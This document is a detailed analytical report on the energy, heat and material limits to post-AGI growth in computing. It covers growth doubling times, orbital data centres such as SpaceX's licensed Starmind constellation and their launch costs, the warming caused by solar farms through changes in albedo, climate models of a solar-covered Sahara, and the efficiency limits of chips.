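Caesium and iodine would run short before the system reached 100 TW. Seawater contains far more iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and other panel designs might do without caesium. At 600 TW, tin and nickel would also exceed present reserves, but reserves grow when prices rise or prospectors find new deposits. Copper is a more serious limit, because all identified deposits, including those too expensive to mine today, hold about 1,500 million tonnes, enough for 1,700 TW. Beyond that, designers would have to use more aluminium.

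These quantities are needed to build the system once. Since its parts last only a year, keeping 600 TW running would take the same amount again every year unless factories recycled nearly all of it. A system of this size would therefore need recycling even if there is enough ore to build it.

### From 20 TW to 600 TW

Raising power use from today's 20 TW to 600 TW, roughly the waste heat that would warm Earth by 1 K, takes about five doublings. A thousandfold increase takes ten. The table shows how long each increase would take at different growth rates.

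| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | To 600 TW | To 1,000 times today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest past doubling of world energy use, 1960–1978 | 18 years | 88 years | 180 years |
| Automated economy that gives up fossil fuels | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Automated economy, 2017 methods | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| Free energy, other industries as today | 5.5 months | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
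| Short-lived solar system, slow end of the range | 1 month | 5 months | 10 months |

The lower rows assume that an automated economy of today's size already exists. Electricity generation would have to double a little over seven times to grow from today's 3.7 TW to 600 TW. If the first doubling took four years, the second two, and each later one between one and two, the expansion would be complete 11 to 17 years after AGI arrived.

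With growth this fast, the effect on the climate would depend heavily on the energy source. Nuclear reactors release about three joules of heat per joule of electricity, so generating 200 TW of electricity with them would cause 1 K of warming. Binder prefers solar power because large nuclear plants take too long to build. Solar power also avoids most of the added heat, but 600 TW of his panels would cover at least a tenth of the world's land.

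### The dispute over a thousandfold rise

In a written dialogue from 2023, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues each forecast when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. Erdil, who took part, gave a median of 2177, although he had co-written the paper that found it very unlikely that physical limits would block explosive growth. The two positions are compatible. The paper puts the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI can replace most workers, and Erdil doubted in the dialogue that such AI would arrive soon. His median for when AI could do 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo.

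Erdil also distrusts arguments that lead to "wild conclusions". He says people can tell a convincing story for a thousandfold rise within 10 or 20 years, or for the opposite, and he finds it hard to judge how much weight to give such stories. Kokotajlo replied that building models and debating them is a better guide than how strange a conclusion seems. They then turned to the question about jobs, so the dialogue contains little argument about energy. Even Erdil's date implies average growth of about 4.6% a year, more than three times the rate in 2025.

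Readers debated the energy question in the comments on the dialogue, *AI Timelines*. One put the chance of a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years at less than 0.1%. He pointed out that world energy use had taken about a century to grow tenfold and that a power station takes 5 to 10 years to build. Others answered that past growth depended on human workers and is a poor guide to an economy run by superintelligent machines. One thought that large-scale fusion, or even collectors surrounding the Sun, could follow AGI within five years unless governments intervened.

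The historical record is good evidence against fast growth without automation, but no past economy could manufacture workers. Long construction times do not rule out fast growth either, because builders could start many small solar fields at once. The sceptic's argument is stronger for plants that have to be large. Kokotajlo allowed about four years between AI being able to do almost all remote work and the thousandfold rise because, he said, replacing workers throughout the economy takes longer than building AI that could do their jobs.

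Cotra later moved her forecast for advanced AI to an earlier date because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks lasting a few hours, though they were less useful outside programming than she had expected. This makes an early start more likely, but it is not evidence about how fast mines, factories and power systems could grow afterwards.

Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* gives more general reasons for doubt. Most economists expect growth to slow, research seems to produce less for the same effort, and many machines are already near their maximum efficiency. Electric motors, for example, turn about 90% of their energy into motion, so better motors cannot multiply output. Part of his evidence is out of date, since he thought the rapid growth in computing for the largest AI training runs had stopped after 2018. The efficiency argument is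 sound but does little to weaken Binder's calculation, which assumes no new technology and gets all its growth from building more machines.

### Delays, slower growth and demand

Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because input-output tables can show how fast industry could expand if its owners wanted it to and governments let them, but not whether they would.

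Binder expects regulation to slow the expansion but not stop it, because a region that banned automated industry would lose it to a neighbour, and a country that gave it up would fall behind its rivals in military production. The eight-week freeze on data-centre permits in Texas is consistent with this view. The argument would not apply to limits that many countries shared and enforced, but Binder, Erdil and Besiroglu all doubt that governments could maintain them.

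A temporary freeze only delays growth, but persistently slow permitting or a lasting shortage of capital would reduce the growth rate itself. If such obstacles held growth in energy use to 14% a year, a thirtyfold rise would take 26 years instead of the five it takes with yearly doubling. The precedents for rapid investment fall well short of a yearly doubling. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%. They argue that AI would only have to double the 15% rate to make growth explosive, but Binder's yearly doubling is more than six times China's peak rate.

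They also estimate from the history of growth that there is a 40% chance that a new bottleneck will appear before growth becomes ten times faster. After looking at land, energy and capital separately, they lower that probability but still take the possibility seriously. Binder argues that even if humans still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That works only if people can move into those jobs, and it would not help with shortages of anything other than labour.

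Lack of demand is the obstacle most likely to end the growth altogether. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At today's energy use per unit of output, producing ten times as much would require 200 TW. Even if all of that energy came from non-solar sources, it would eventually warm Earth by only about a third of a degree. Warming would reach the 1 K ceiling only if the owners of automated industry wanted far more output than this, whether for weapons, further expansion or computing.

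## The view that AI computing will move to orbit

Computing could grow beyond the limits of Earth's power supply, and even its heat ceiling, if some of it moved to orbit. An orbital data centre is a satellite or group of satellites that runs computers on sunlight and radiates their heat into space. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has the largest plan for orbital data centres, said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. Most independent estimates give a later date, and some analysts doubt that it will ever happen.

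### The case for orbit

In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, a study for the research group Forethought, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) call the cost of energy the main argument for orbit. The best place to collect sunlight is a dawn–dusk orbit, which runs close to the poles and follows the line between day and night, so the satellite rarely enters Earth's shadow. Forethought calculates that a surface facing the Sun in this orbit receives an average of 1,220 to 1,290 W per square metre. Excellent sites on the ground receive 270 to 410 because of night, weather and the atmosphere. The same panel therefore produces three to five times as much energy in orbit, and it needs few batteries.

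Satellites also need no grid connection. SpaceX's *STARMIND*, a page about its planned constellation, calls orbit the fastest way to expand because electricity is getting harder to find on Earth. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* lists what an operator could avoid, including new substations, a large water supply, environmental studies and land disputes.

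SpaceX adds that its satellites need no chillers, cooling towers or fans, which would cut the power spent on cooling by a factor of ten. Total power use would fall by much less, since cooling and all other overheads together added only 7 to 19% to the servers' power in Zhang and colleagues' simulations of liquid cooling on Earth.

SpaceX's stated ambitions go well beyond avoiding the grid. In its application, SpaceX calls the constellation a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", as quoted in a notice from the US satellite regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026). Such a civilisation would use all the power of its star.

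### What companies are building

SpaceX's first design, AI1, carries about one rack of AI servers. Tom's Hardware reports that Musk compared the satellite's power to that of a single Nvidia GB300 rack, which draws around 140 kW on the ground. The original design supplied its computers with 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026) reports that Musk raised those figures in July 2026 to about 160 and 250 kW, with batteries helping to meet the peak. He explained that chips answering requests around the clock draw about two-thirds of their peak power on average. Jin's *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (2026) reports that the solar panels will deliver more than 250 kW, a fifth more than those of the International Space Station.

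SpaceX is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, and plans to start producing and launching thousands of these satellites as soon as late 2027. Its competitors are at an earlier stage. UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google launched a test satellite on a SpaceX rocket in October 2026 for its Suncatcher project. Google later said it had received the first AI response generated in orbit by a TPU, its own AI chip.

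Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied to the FCC in March 2026 for up to 51,600 satellites for its Sunrise project, which would also provide regular launches for its New Glenn rocket. The startup Starcloud, which plans to use Nvidia chips, has applied for 88,000 satellites. In China, the Three-Body Computing Constellation already has 12 satellites in operation and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3.

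Like the requests for grid connections in Texas, these applications probably overstate how much companies will build.

### The licence for a million satellites

On 25 November 2026, the FCC authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites for the constellation, which SpaceX calls Starmind. Amazon's satellite subsidiary, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse. The L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that the objections were partly about collisions, failures to dispose of old satellites, and casualties.

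IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) reports that SpaceX must have its first satellite in service by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040, or its authorisation will become invalid. If SpaceX only just met the 2038 deadline, it would then have to add 250,000 satellites a year, more than twenty times the number in its present Starlink internet network. It would also have to replace old satellites during that time, since the first generations may work for only about five years.

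SpaceX has asked to use orbits from 500 to 1,002 km, but the FCC has accepted its plan for limiting debris only below 600 km. SpaceX must file a final plan before putting satellites any higher, so most of the range still needs a decision.

The energy argument depends on the orbit. Báo Mới's *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026) reports that the lowest of Starmind's six main orbital bands lies at 550 to 568 km and is tilted 26 to 32 degrees to the equator. A satellite there spends roughly a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow, so it would need batteries to keep working. Its panels would produce only two to three times as much energy as panels at a good site on the ground. Replying to a reader of Forethought's forum post of the study (2026), Parrack suggests that dawn–dusk satellites should fly at about 675 km or higher to avoid occasional shading.

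The FCC also postponed a decision on SpaceX's request for an exemption from a disposal rule. The rule requires satellites that end their missions below 2,000 km to re-enter the atmosphere. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026) quotes the order's description of the result, "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part".

The FCC's licence is not evidence that the project will be profitable, because the FCC assessed matters such as debris and radio interference. Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026) says that the satellites will communicate mainly by laser, with radio as a backup for tracking and control, and that nobody has yet demonstrated the economic benefits at this scale.

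Computing in orbit still requires regulators' approval. SpaceX waited almost ten months for its answer, longer than the eight-week permit freeze in Texas. David T, a reader of the Forethought study who works in a related field, points out that a developer on Earth can choose among many countries and regions, while a satellite company can go to essentially one regulator for its radio and launch licences.

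### Why the price of launch decides the cost

Sunlight in orbit is free, but every panel, radiator and computer has to be launched there. Parrack and Moorhouse put the current launch price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. They find that solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on Earth if the launch price fell to about $250 per kilogram, and would be cheaper than any current source on Earth at about $50.

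SpaceX's figures for AI1 show why the launch price matters. The company claims 70 kW per ton, so the original 150 kW design would weigh about 2.1 tonnes, or 18 kg for each kilowatt of average computing power. One kilowatt of computing uses 44 MWh over five years, so dividing the cost of launching 18 kg by 44 gives the launch cost per MWh. The table lists this cost at the launch prices that different authors treat as thresholds.

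| Launch price per kg | Why this price matters | Launch cost per average kW | Launch cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Current price, Parrack and Moorhouse | $27,000 | $610 |
| $500 | Orbit can compete, Starcloud's chief executive | $8,900 | $200 |
| $250 | Power costs the same as off-grid power on Earth, Parrack and Moorhouse | $4,500 | $100 |
| $200 | Launch costs about as much as electricity on Earth, Google | $3,600 | $82 |
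| $100 | Whole data centre costs about the same, Forethought | $1,800 | $41 |
| $50 | Power is cheaper than any source on Earth, Parrack and Moorhouse | $890 | $20 |

At today's launch price, putting enough satellite into orbit to run a $20,000, 1 kW chip would cost more than the chip. At $200 per kilogram, launch would add about $82 per MWh, close to a data centre's grid electricity price of $80 per MWh. This agrees with the Google researchers' threshold, but the $82 excludes the cost of the satellite itself.

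The study has a second threshold, at about $100, because matching the cost of a whole data centre is harder than matching the cost of power. It compares a gigawatt of computing in orbit with a data centre on Earth under favourable assumptions, and it requires somewhat lighter servers and cooling systems. At $50, with much lighter satellites, computing in orbit might save money. But electricity is only about 15% of the cost of running a chip on Earth, so even if power in orbit were free, moving there could save at most that 15% plus the cost of the building and its equipment.

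These prices depend almost entirely on Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, becoming as reusable as the company's older Falcon rockets. By the time of the licence, SpaceX had caught a returning Starship with mechanical arms at its Texas launch pad. But its booster, the lower part of the rocket, had exploded a day earlier, according to the L.A. Times, so SpaceX had not yet recovered both parts of the same rocket.

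The $250 threshold also depends on what off-grid power costs on Earth. The study uses two comparisons, one of which adds a gas turbine. The other is an all-renewable system with 80 hours of battery storage, which costs $20,307 per kilowatt of continuous power, including $14,000 for batteries. Spread over five years without interest, that is $463 per MWh. Five years is a reasonable life for a satellite, but a solar farm can run for decades. Over 20 years at 7% interest, the same system would cost about $220 per MWh if its batteries lasted that long, and orbit would need a lower launch price to match it.

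### Broken chips and slow links

A technician on Earth can replace a broken chip and keep using the rack, its power supply and its cooling, but a chip that breaks in orbit stays broken, and the panels and radiators that served it go to waste. Parrack and Moorhouse assume that 9% of chips fail each year, a rate they derive from Meta's report on training its Llama 3 models. At that rate, 38% of the original chips would have failed after five years. They therefore estimate that an operator would have to buy and launch about 38% more of everything except chips.

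The true rate could be higher or lower. David T considers it generous to assume that chips fail no faster in space than on the ground. He also objects to assuming that the hardware has the same working life in both places, because an operator on Earth can keep chips running as long as they are useful, replace them early or sell them. A satellite's owner has to keep the chips on board until the satellite leaves orbit.

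Communication between satellites limits the work they can do. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so the study predicts that orbital data centres will begin with inference, or running models that are already trained. One reader, Denkenberger, doubted that even inference would be easy, since any one satellite is overhead for only a few minutes. Parrack replied that other satellites could relay the request to the computers and pass back the reply. In his example, sending 100 gigabytes takes about eight seconds over a fast link, and relaying it through 15 satellites each way adds less than a fifth of a second.

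Denkenberger also challenged the study's finding that cooling might cost less in orbit. The study estimates that cooling on Earth costs $2.5 to 3.0 billion per gigawatt, but he cited a figure of about $0.7 billion from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. He still agreed that cooling would not make orbital computing uneconomical.

Parrack and Moorhouse conclude that orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. If Starship stays on schedule, they expect orbital costs to match those of today's data centres on Earth within three to five years, and they think orbit could credibly take much or even most of the new capacity built in the 2030s. Chip production might then be a tighter limit than launches.

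The forecast assumes that AI does not transform the economy first. The forecasters suggest that in an industrial explosion, the pressure to grow quickly might lead companies to burn oil and gas on Earth before moving to space.

### Other cost estimates

The consultancy BCG estimates that an orbital data centre would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on Earth today. It thinks the technology could work at scale within five to ten years but is unlikely to compete on cost. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) puts the cost at about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, a ratio of more than four. Futurum's figures leave out the chips, and adding $20 per watt for them to both sides reduces the ratio to 2.6, which is within BCG's range.

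Philip Johnston, the head of Starcloud, is far more optimistic. He thinks the infrastructure in orbit could cost less than $5 million per megawatt, compared with $12 million to $15 million in the United States. He also thinks orbit can compete once launch costs about $500 per kilogram. At that price, launching a satellite like AI1 would alone cost nearly $9 million per megawatt, so he is either assuming a much lighter satellite or leaving out the cost of launch.

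Orbital computing may remain expensive even if rockets become cheaper. UA.News cites an analysis by Andrew Cavalier of ABI Research, who assumed a launch price of only $44 per kilogram and found that radiation protection, cooling and reliability measures could still make orbital computing significantly more expensive. Brandon Lucia, an engineering professor who works on computers for satellites, estimates that maintenance could be ten times as costly and complex in space as on Earth, and in some cases a hundred times.

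Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, expect computing in orbit to cost the same as computing on Earth in the late 2030s, though orbital data centres could start to be viable sooner. Their date is several years later than Parrack and Moorhouse's and about a decade later than Musk's. The earlier dates depend on one rocket that is still in testing, so the late 2030s seem the safer expectation for large-scale use.

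### The plans in watts

At 160 kW of average computing power per satellite, the FCC's deadlines correspond to the amounts below. The last row assumes that satellites last five years and uses Musk's optimistic scenario, reported by UA.News, in which SpaceX eventually launches about 200 GW of computing a year.

| Satellites in orbit | Average power | Compared with all data centres in 2025 (55 GW) | Share of primary power (20 TW) |
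|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, due by 2035 | 16 GW | 0.3 times | 0.08% |
| 500,000, due by 2038 | 80 GW | 1.5 times | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000, due by 2040 | 160 GW | 3 times | 0.8% |
| Five years of launches at 200 GW a year | 1,000 GW | 18 times | 5% |

The first 100,000 satellites would have about as much power as 20 campuses the size of the one Oracle is building at Abilene. Musk's scenario would take 1.25 million satellites a year, so SpaceX would use up its licence in less than ten months. In February 2026, he predicted that launches would reach "a few hundred gigawatts per year" in about five years, before the FCC requires even 100,000 satellites.

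A million satellites would be a large addition to the world's computing. If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 14% a year after 2030, it would reach about 400 GW in 2040. Moving 160 GW of that to orbit would reduce the demand for grid connections, but at the same growth rate, use on Earth would return to 400 GW in about four years.

The IEA expects the shortages on Earth to ease after 2030, and Parrack and Moorhouse expect little computing in orbit before then. By the time satellites are cheap enough, the delays on Earth that make them attractive may have eased.

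Moving 160 GW to orbit would make almost no difference to Earth's temperature. Using that much power on the ground would add 0.0003 W of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, about a four-thousandth of what it takes to warm the planet by 1 K. A radiator in low orbit with its edge towards Earth would still send about a quarter of its heat down to the planet from 550 km, and about a fifth from 1,000 km, based on the geometry Parrack gives. Running 590 TW of computing in orbit, enough to cause 1 K of warming if it ran on the ground, would take about 3.7 billion satellites like AI1.

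## How much sunlight Earth-based computing could use

Solar panels can add heat to Earth because they absorb light that would otherwise have gone back to space. How much they add depends mainly on what kind of ground they cover. Balbi and Lingam therefore argue that ever-growing energy use would overheat a planet even if all the energy came from its star. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that solar power avoids the heat ceiling, since it uses energy that was already reaching Earth, and they compare humanity's energy use with all the sunlight that arrives.

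### From the top of the atmosphere to the panel

Earth intercepts an average of 340 W of sunlight per square metre. Clouds and air reflect about 75 W of this and absorb about 80 W. The other 185 W reaches the surface, which reflects 25 W and absorbs 160 W. Over the whole planet, about 94,000 TW reaches the surface, of which about 27,600 TW falls on land.

Physics limits a solar cell with one light-absorbing layer to converting about a third of sunlight into electricity, and good commercial panels convert a little over 20%. At 20% efficiency, panels covering all land would produce about 5,500 TW. The estimate of roughly 6,000 TW assumes that all land receives 200 W per square metre, as a sunny site does. Both figures are close to 300 times the world's primary power use.

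Solar farms produce much less per square metre of land, because operators leave gaps between the rows to avoid shading and let vehicles through. *Photovoltaic fields largely outperform afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies* (Stern, Muller and colleagues, 2023) covers a desert solar field where 12%-efficient panels occupied 43% of the site. The field produced 123 kWh per square metre of land a year, an average of 14 W. The paper's figures for fields in Germany and Panama work out to 10 and 15 W. Modern panels with the same spacing would raise the desert figure to about 25 W.

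The table gives the land needed at the measured 14 W per square metre and at 40 W per square metre, which would require 20%-efficient panels laid edge to edge at a sunny site. The 600 TW row matches the heat ceiling for 1 K of warming.

| Average electricity | Land at 14 W per m² | Land at 40 W per m² |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres in 2030, IEA projection (0.108 TW) | 7,700 km² | 2,700 km² |
| Today's primary power (20 TW) | 1.4 million km², 1% of land | 0.5 million km², 0.3% |
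| 600 TW | 43 million km², 29% | 15 million km², 10% |
| 6,000 TW | more than all land | all land |

Land will therefore not limit solar-powered computing for a long time. But generating 600 TW would take more than one and a half times the area of the Sahara, even with panels laid edge to edge.

### Why a panel can warm the planet

Electricity from a solar panel ends as heat in a computer, but the bare ground would have turned the same sunlight into heat anyway. The planet gains heat only if the panel absorbs more sunlight than the ground did. For each joule of electricity, the extra heat absorbed at the surface is

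**H = (α_ground − α_panel) / η**

where α is the albedo and η is the share of the sunlight falling on the site that becomes electricity.

Suppose a bright desert receives an average of 240 W per square metre and has an albedo of 0.3. The sand absorbs 168 W. A panel with an albedo of 0.1 absorbs 216 W, of which it sends 48 W to a data centre as electricity. The extra heat is 216 − 168 = 48 W, so solar power in this desert adds a joule of heat for every joule of electricity.

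On darker ground with an albedo of 0.15, the same panel would add only 12 W of heat, a quarter of the electricity it produced. Open ocean under a high Sun has an albedo below 0.1, so floating panels would add almost no heat and could reflect slightly more light than the water.

Clouds and air weaken the effect because clouds send some of the light that bare ground reflects back down, and the air absorbs some of it before it can escape to space. If a quarter of the reflected light stays on Earth, which is a reasonable rough figure, the desert panel adds 36 W of heat instead of 48 W. Clouds also reduce the sunlight reaching the ground, but that lowers the electricity and the extra heat by the same proportion.

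Balbi and Lingam calculate less added heat, at most 0.3 W per watt of power. Their formula assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power. At 20% efficiency, panels that darken the ground by the same amount produce a fifth as much electricity, so the added heat per watt is five times as high.

Their estimate is also too high because it uses the planet's overall albedo of 0.3. Clouds and air account for about three-quarters of that reflection, and panels on the ground cannot prevent it. In their extreme case, perfectly black panels covering the whole planet add 102 W per square metre, more than enough for a runaway greenhouse. But such panels could add at most the 25 W per square metre that the surface reflects.

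Covering only the land with solar panels would still add roughly 2,000 to 3,000 TW of heat, if land reflects 20 to 25% of the sunlight it receives and the panels reflect 10%. That would warm the planet by 3.5 to 5 K, before allowing for feedbacks that strengthen as the planet warms. Producing 5,500 TW from non-solar sources would warm it by more than 9 K, even if no heat were lost in generating the electricity.

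Collectors in space could supply more power than collectors on the ground, but any energy they sent down would add to what the planet already receives. All of it would count towards the heat ceiling, as fusion power would.

### What happens at existing solar farms

In the desert that Stern and colleagues measured, the solar field lowered the albedo from 0.38 to 0.17. The table applies the formula to their figures for three climates, assuming that a quarter of the reflected light would have stayed on Earth. The last column shows how much electricity each kind of site could supply before the added heat caused 1 K of warming, ignoring limits on land.

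| Climate | Albedo of the ground | Albedo of the solar field | Heat added per joule of electricity | Electricity at 1 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.38 | 0.17 | 2.7 J | 220 TW |
| Tropical | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.7 J | 850 TW |
| Temperate | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.5 J | 1,100 TW |

Per joule of electricity, the desert field adds almost as much heat as a nuclear power station. Modern panels would cut the field's heat to about 1.5 joules per joule of electricity because they produce nearly twice as much electricity while darkening the ground by the same amount.

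The extra heat did not make the field's surface hotter. At midday in summer, the panels and the nearby desert were both close to 50 °C. But the field passed 358 W per square metre to the air, compared with 199 W from the desert, partly because air carried heat away from the panels more easily.

*A mosaic of microclimates*, a review, reports that albedo fell from 0.31 to 0.20 at a solar farm in Arizona, but most solar farms darken the ground much less. Across 116 sites observed by satellite, the average fall was 0.016, with the largest falls in deserts. With typical spacing and panels, the average fall would add 0.1 to 0.2 J of heat per joule of electricity. Satellite images can blend panels with the surrounding land, so both figures may be too low.

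Solar panels can cool a place if its surfaces are darker than the panels. *Physical analysis of the environmental impacts of fishery complementary photovoltaic power plant* describes simulations by Millstein and Menon in which panels raised the albedo of American cities and cooled them, but darkened and warmed the desert. *Photovoltaic drives 100× carbon reduction and albedo-driven cooling exceeding forestation* (2025) also reports that solar plants have a cooling effect from albedo. Whether panels warm or cool a place therefore depends on the site.

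Solar power that replaces fossil fuels has a much larger benefit. Stern and colleagues calculate that avoided carbon emissions offset the warming from the darker surface after about 2.5 years, or 1.4 years if the panels replace coal. This is a strong argument for building solar farms in deserts today, but it would not apply to the growth from 20 to 600 TW. By then there would be no fossil fuel left to replace, so no avoided emissions would offset the added heat.

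### Climate models of a solar Sahara

Solar farms on this scale would also change winds and rain. In *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara* (Li and colleagues, 2018), simulated wind turbines and solar panels covering the desert raised local temperatures and more than doubled rainfall, especially in the Sahel, the dry belt along the desert's southern edge. Dark panels heated the air, which rose and drew in moist air from the sea. The turbines added to this by slowing the wind. The extra rain let more plants grow, which darkened the ground further.

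The model behind the Sahara result was coarse. According to *20% of US electricity from wind will have limited impacts*, it had only eight atmospheric layers and grid cells of about 3.75 degrees, or some 400 km, and it simulated only the atmosphere, not the ocean. The same paper's simulations, with 4 km cells, found far smaller changes in rainfall from realistic wind farms in the eastern United States. They covered a different region and much less construction, so they do not refute the Sahara result.

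In *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a model that also simulated the ocean, sea ice and vegetation. They compared today's Sahara with one in which solar panels covered 20% or 50% of the land. A later presentation, *Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), gives the electricity produced and these results.

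| Result | 20% of the Sahara | 50% of the Sahara |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, without shading by plants | 91 TW | 218 TW |
| Warming in the Sahara | 1.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Extra rain in the Sahara, per day | 0.1 mm | 0.4 mm |
| Average global warming | 0.16 °C | 0.39 °C |
| Change in Arctic sea ice | −0.7% | −5.3% |

Dividing the electricity by the global warming gives 560 to 570 TW per degree. Non-solar heat would warm the planet by about 1 K at 590 TW, so the simulated Sahara farms would not raise the limit that warming sets on power use. The simple desert example above gives 1 K at 790 TW. Spreading vegetation probably explains part of the difference, and the model may respond more strongly to heat than the central estimate of λ implies.

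The electricity estimates are also optimistic. They imply almost 50 W per square metre of solar farm, more than three times the output Stern and colleagues measured. A farm that darkened the desert as much but produced less electricity would cause more warming per unit of electricity.

The simulated solar farms also shifted the tropical rain belt north, and the Amazon lost roughly as much rainfall as the Sahara gained, according to Lu and Smith in *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy*. More tropical cyclones reached the coasts of North America and East Asia. Evidence from about 6,000 years ago, when the Sahara was green, appears to support the general pattern. But the model left out the desert dust that fertilises the Amazon and the Atlantic, so a greener Sahara could have larger effects than the model predicted.

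Such changes would also affect solar power elsewhere. *Large-scale photovoltaic solar farms in the Sahara affect solar power generation potential* (Long, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that altered cloud cover would reduce the potential output of panels in places such as southern Europe and India and raise it in others, including Central and South America. In distant regions the seasonal changes reached about 5% in either direction. pv magazine's *Covering Sahara desert with solar plants may increase cloud cover* (2024) reports that the effects were limited when panels covered 5% of the desert. At the measured 14 W per square metre, panels on that area would still produce about 6 TW, more than a hundred times what data centres use today.

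Spreading the solar farms over several deserts would avoid concentrating so much heat in one region. Researchers are still studying how climate effects grow with the area covered. *Simulating Climate Responses to Large-Scale Photovoltaic Deployment with PlaSim* (Samanta and Rehfeld, 2026) proposes checking global simulations against observations of existing farms.

### Wind, rivers and underground heat

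Wind and hydropower add almost no heat, but they provide too little power to replace sunlight at this scale. The Sun supplies roughly 1,000 TW to the world's winds. Turbines could capture only a fraction of this because each one slows the air reaching those behind it. Very large wind farms produce at most about 1 W per square metre of land, so covering all land with them would yield no more than about 150 TW.

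According to a summary of *Self-Limiting Effects of Global-Scale Desert Solar Farms*, covering 20% of the deserts on five continents with solar panels would slow winds near the ground by 7% and cut wind generation by 312 TWh a year. The farms would also lose 22 TWh a year of their own output. These losses average about 36 GW and 3 GW, which are negligible beside the tens of terawatts the panels would produce, so the title's "self-limiting" overstates the effect on solar power.

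Rivers carry about 40,000 cubic kilometres of water to the sea each year. If it all fell 400 metres through perfect turbines, it would produce about 5 TW. Tides dissipate less than 4 TW worldwide.

Geothermal power has a low sustainable limit too. Radioactive decay inside Earth releases about 38 TW, and heat left over from the planet's formation brings the total flow to nearly 50 TW. Most of this heat is too spread out to use, and power stations would convert perhaps a tenth of it into electricity. Deep wells could extract stored heat much faster than it is replaced, but that heat would warm the surface like any other non-solar energy.

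### The cost to ecosystems and food

Edge-to-edge panels would need 15 million square kilometres to generate 600 TW, slightly less than the world's cropland, which covers about 16 million. Solar farms with the output measured in deserts would need 43 million, about as much as all cropland and pasture together. Building them on farmland would threaten food supplies because the panels would block sunlight that crops need. Stern and colleagues consider deserts and other drylands more suitable, but 43 million square kilometres is almost three-quarters of that land.

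Shade from solar farms can help plants in dry places, and *Increased terrestrial ecosystem carbon storage associated with global utility-scale photovoltaic installation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) links large solar farms to more carbon stored in ecosystems. The farms also change habitats. In the studies collected in *A mosaic of microclimates*, panels that slowed the wind cut its speed beneath them by 30 to 56%. These findings come from farms with open ground between the rows, whereas solar film rolled over the ground edge to edge would leave no room for plants to grow or animals to move.

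Large solar farms in deserts could also affect the water supply of people who live there. pv magazine's *Large-scale PV could intensify water stress in China's Tarim Basin* (2026) describes a simulation in which panels covered most of a dry basin in western China and generated more electricity than the world now uses. The region depends on rivers fed by snow and shrinking glaciers, and the researchers found that the farms could put its water supply at greater risk.

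## How much computation a planetary power budget allows

Whether power or efficiency limits computing more tightly depends on the kind of computer. Today's transistor technology could become roughly 200 times more efficient, while data centres' power use could grow about 10,000-fold, from about 55 GW to 600 TW, before the waste heat warmed Earth by 1 K. Efficiency is therefore the tighter limit for this technology. A computer close to the Landauer bound would be several million times more efficient than today's chips, so power would be the tighter limit.

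### What today's chips achieve

A chip's efficiency depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes much less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, and many AI calculations work well with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia publishes figures for a 100 MW site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, the 2026 generation. At peak, the site performs 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second with 4-bit numbers, 7 × 10^20 with 8-bit numbers and 1.6 × 10^20 with 16-bit numbers. Dividing these rates by 100 MW gives the efficiencies in the table, which compares them with those of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, and with two estimated limits.

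| FLOP per joule | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, chip alone | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.8 × 10^12 | – |
| Rubin, chip alone | 2.2 × 10^12 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^13 |
| Rubin, whole site | 1.6 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| Limit of present transistor technology | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 4.7 × 10^15 |
| Landauer bound, ten erasures per operation | – | 3 × 10^19 | – |

The chip-only figures for Rubin assume that it draws 1,800 W, the value Nvidia uses for one of its configurations. All the figures for existing chips are peaks, and real programs often leave chips idle while they wait for data.

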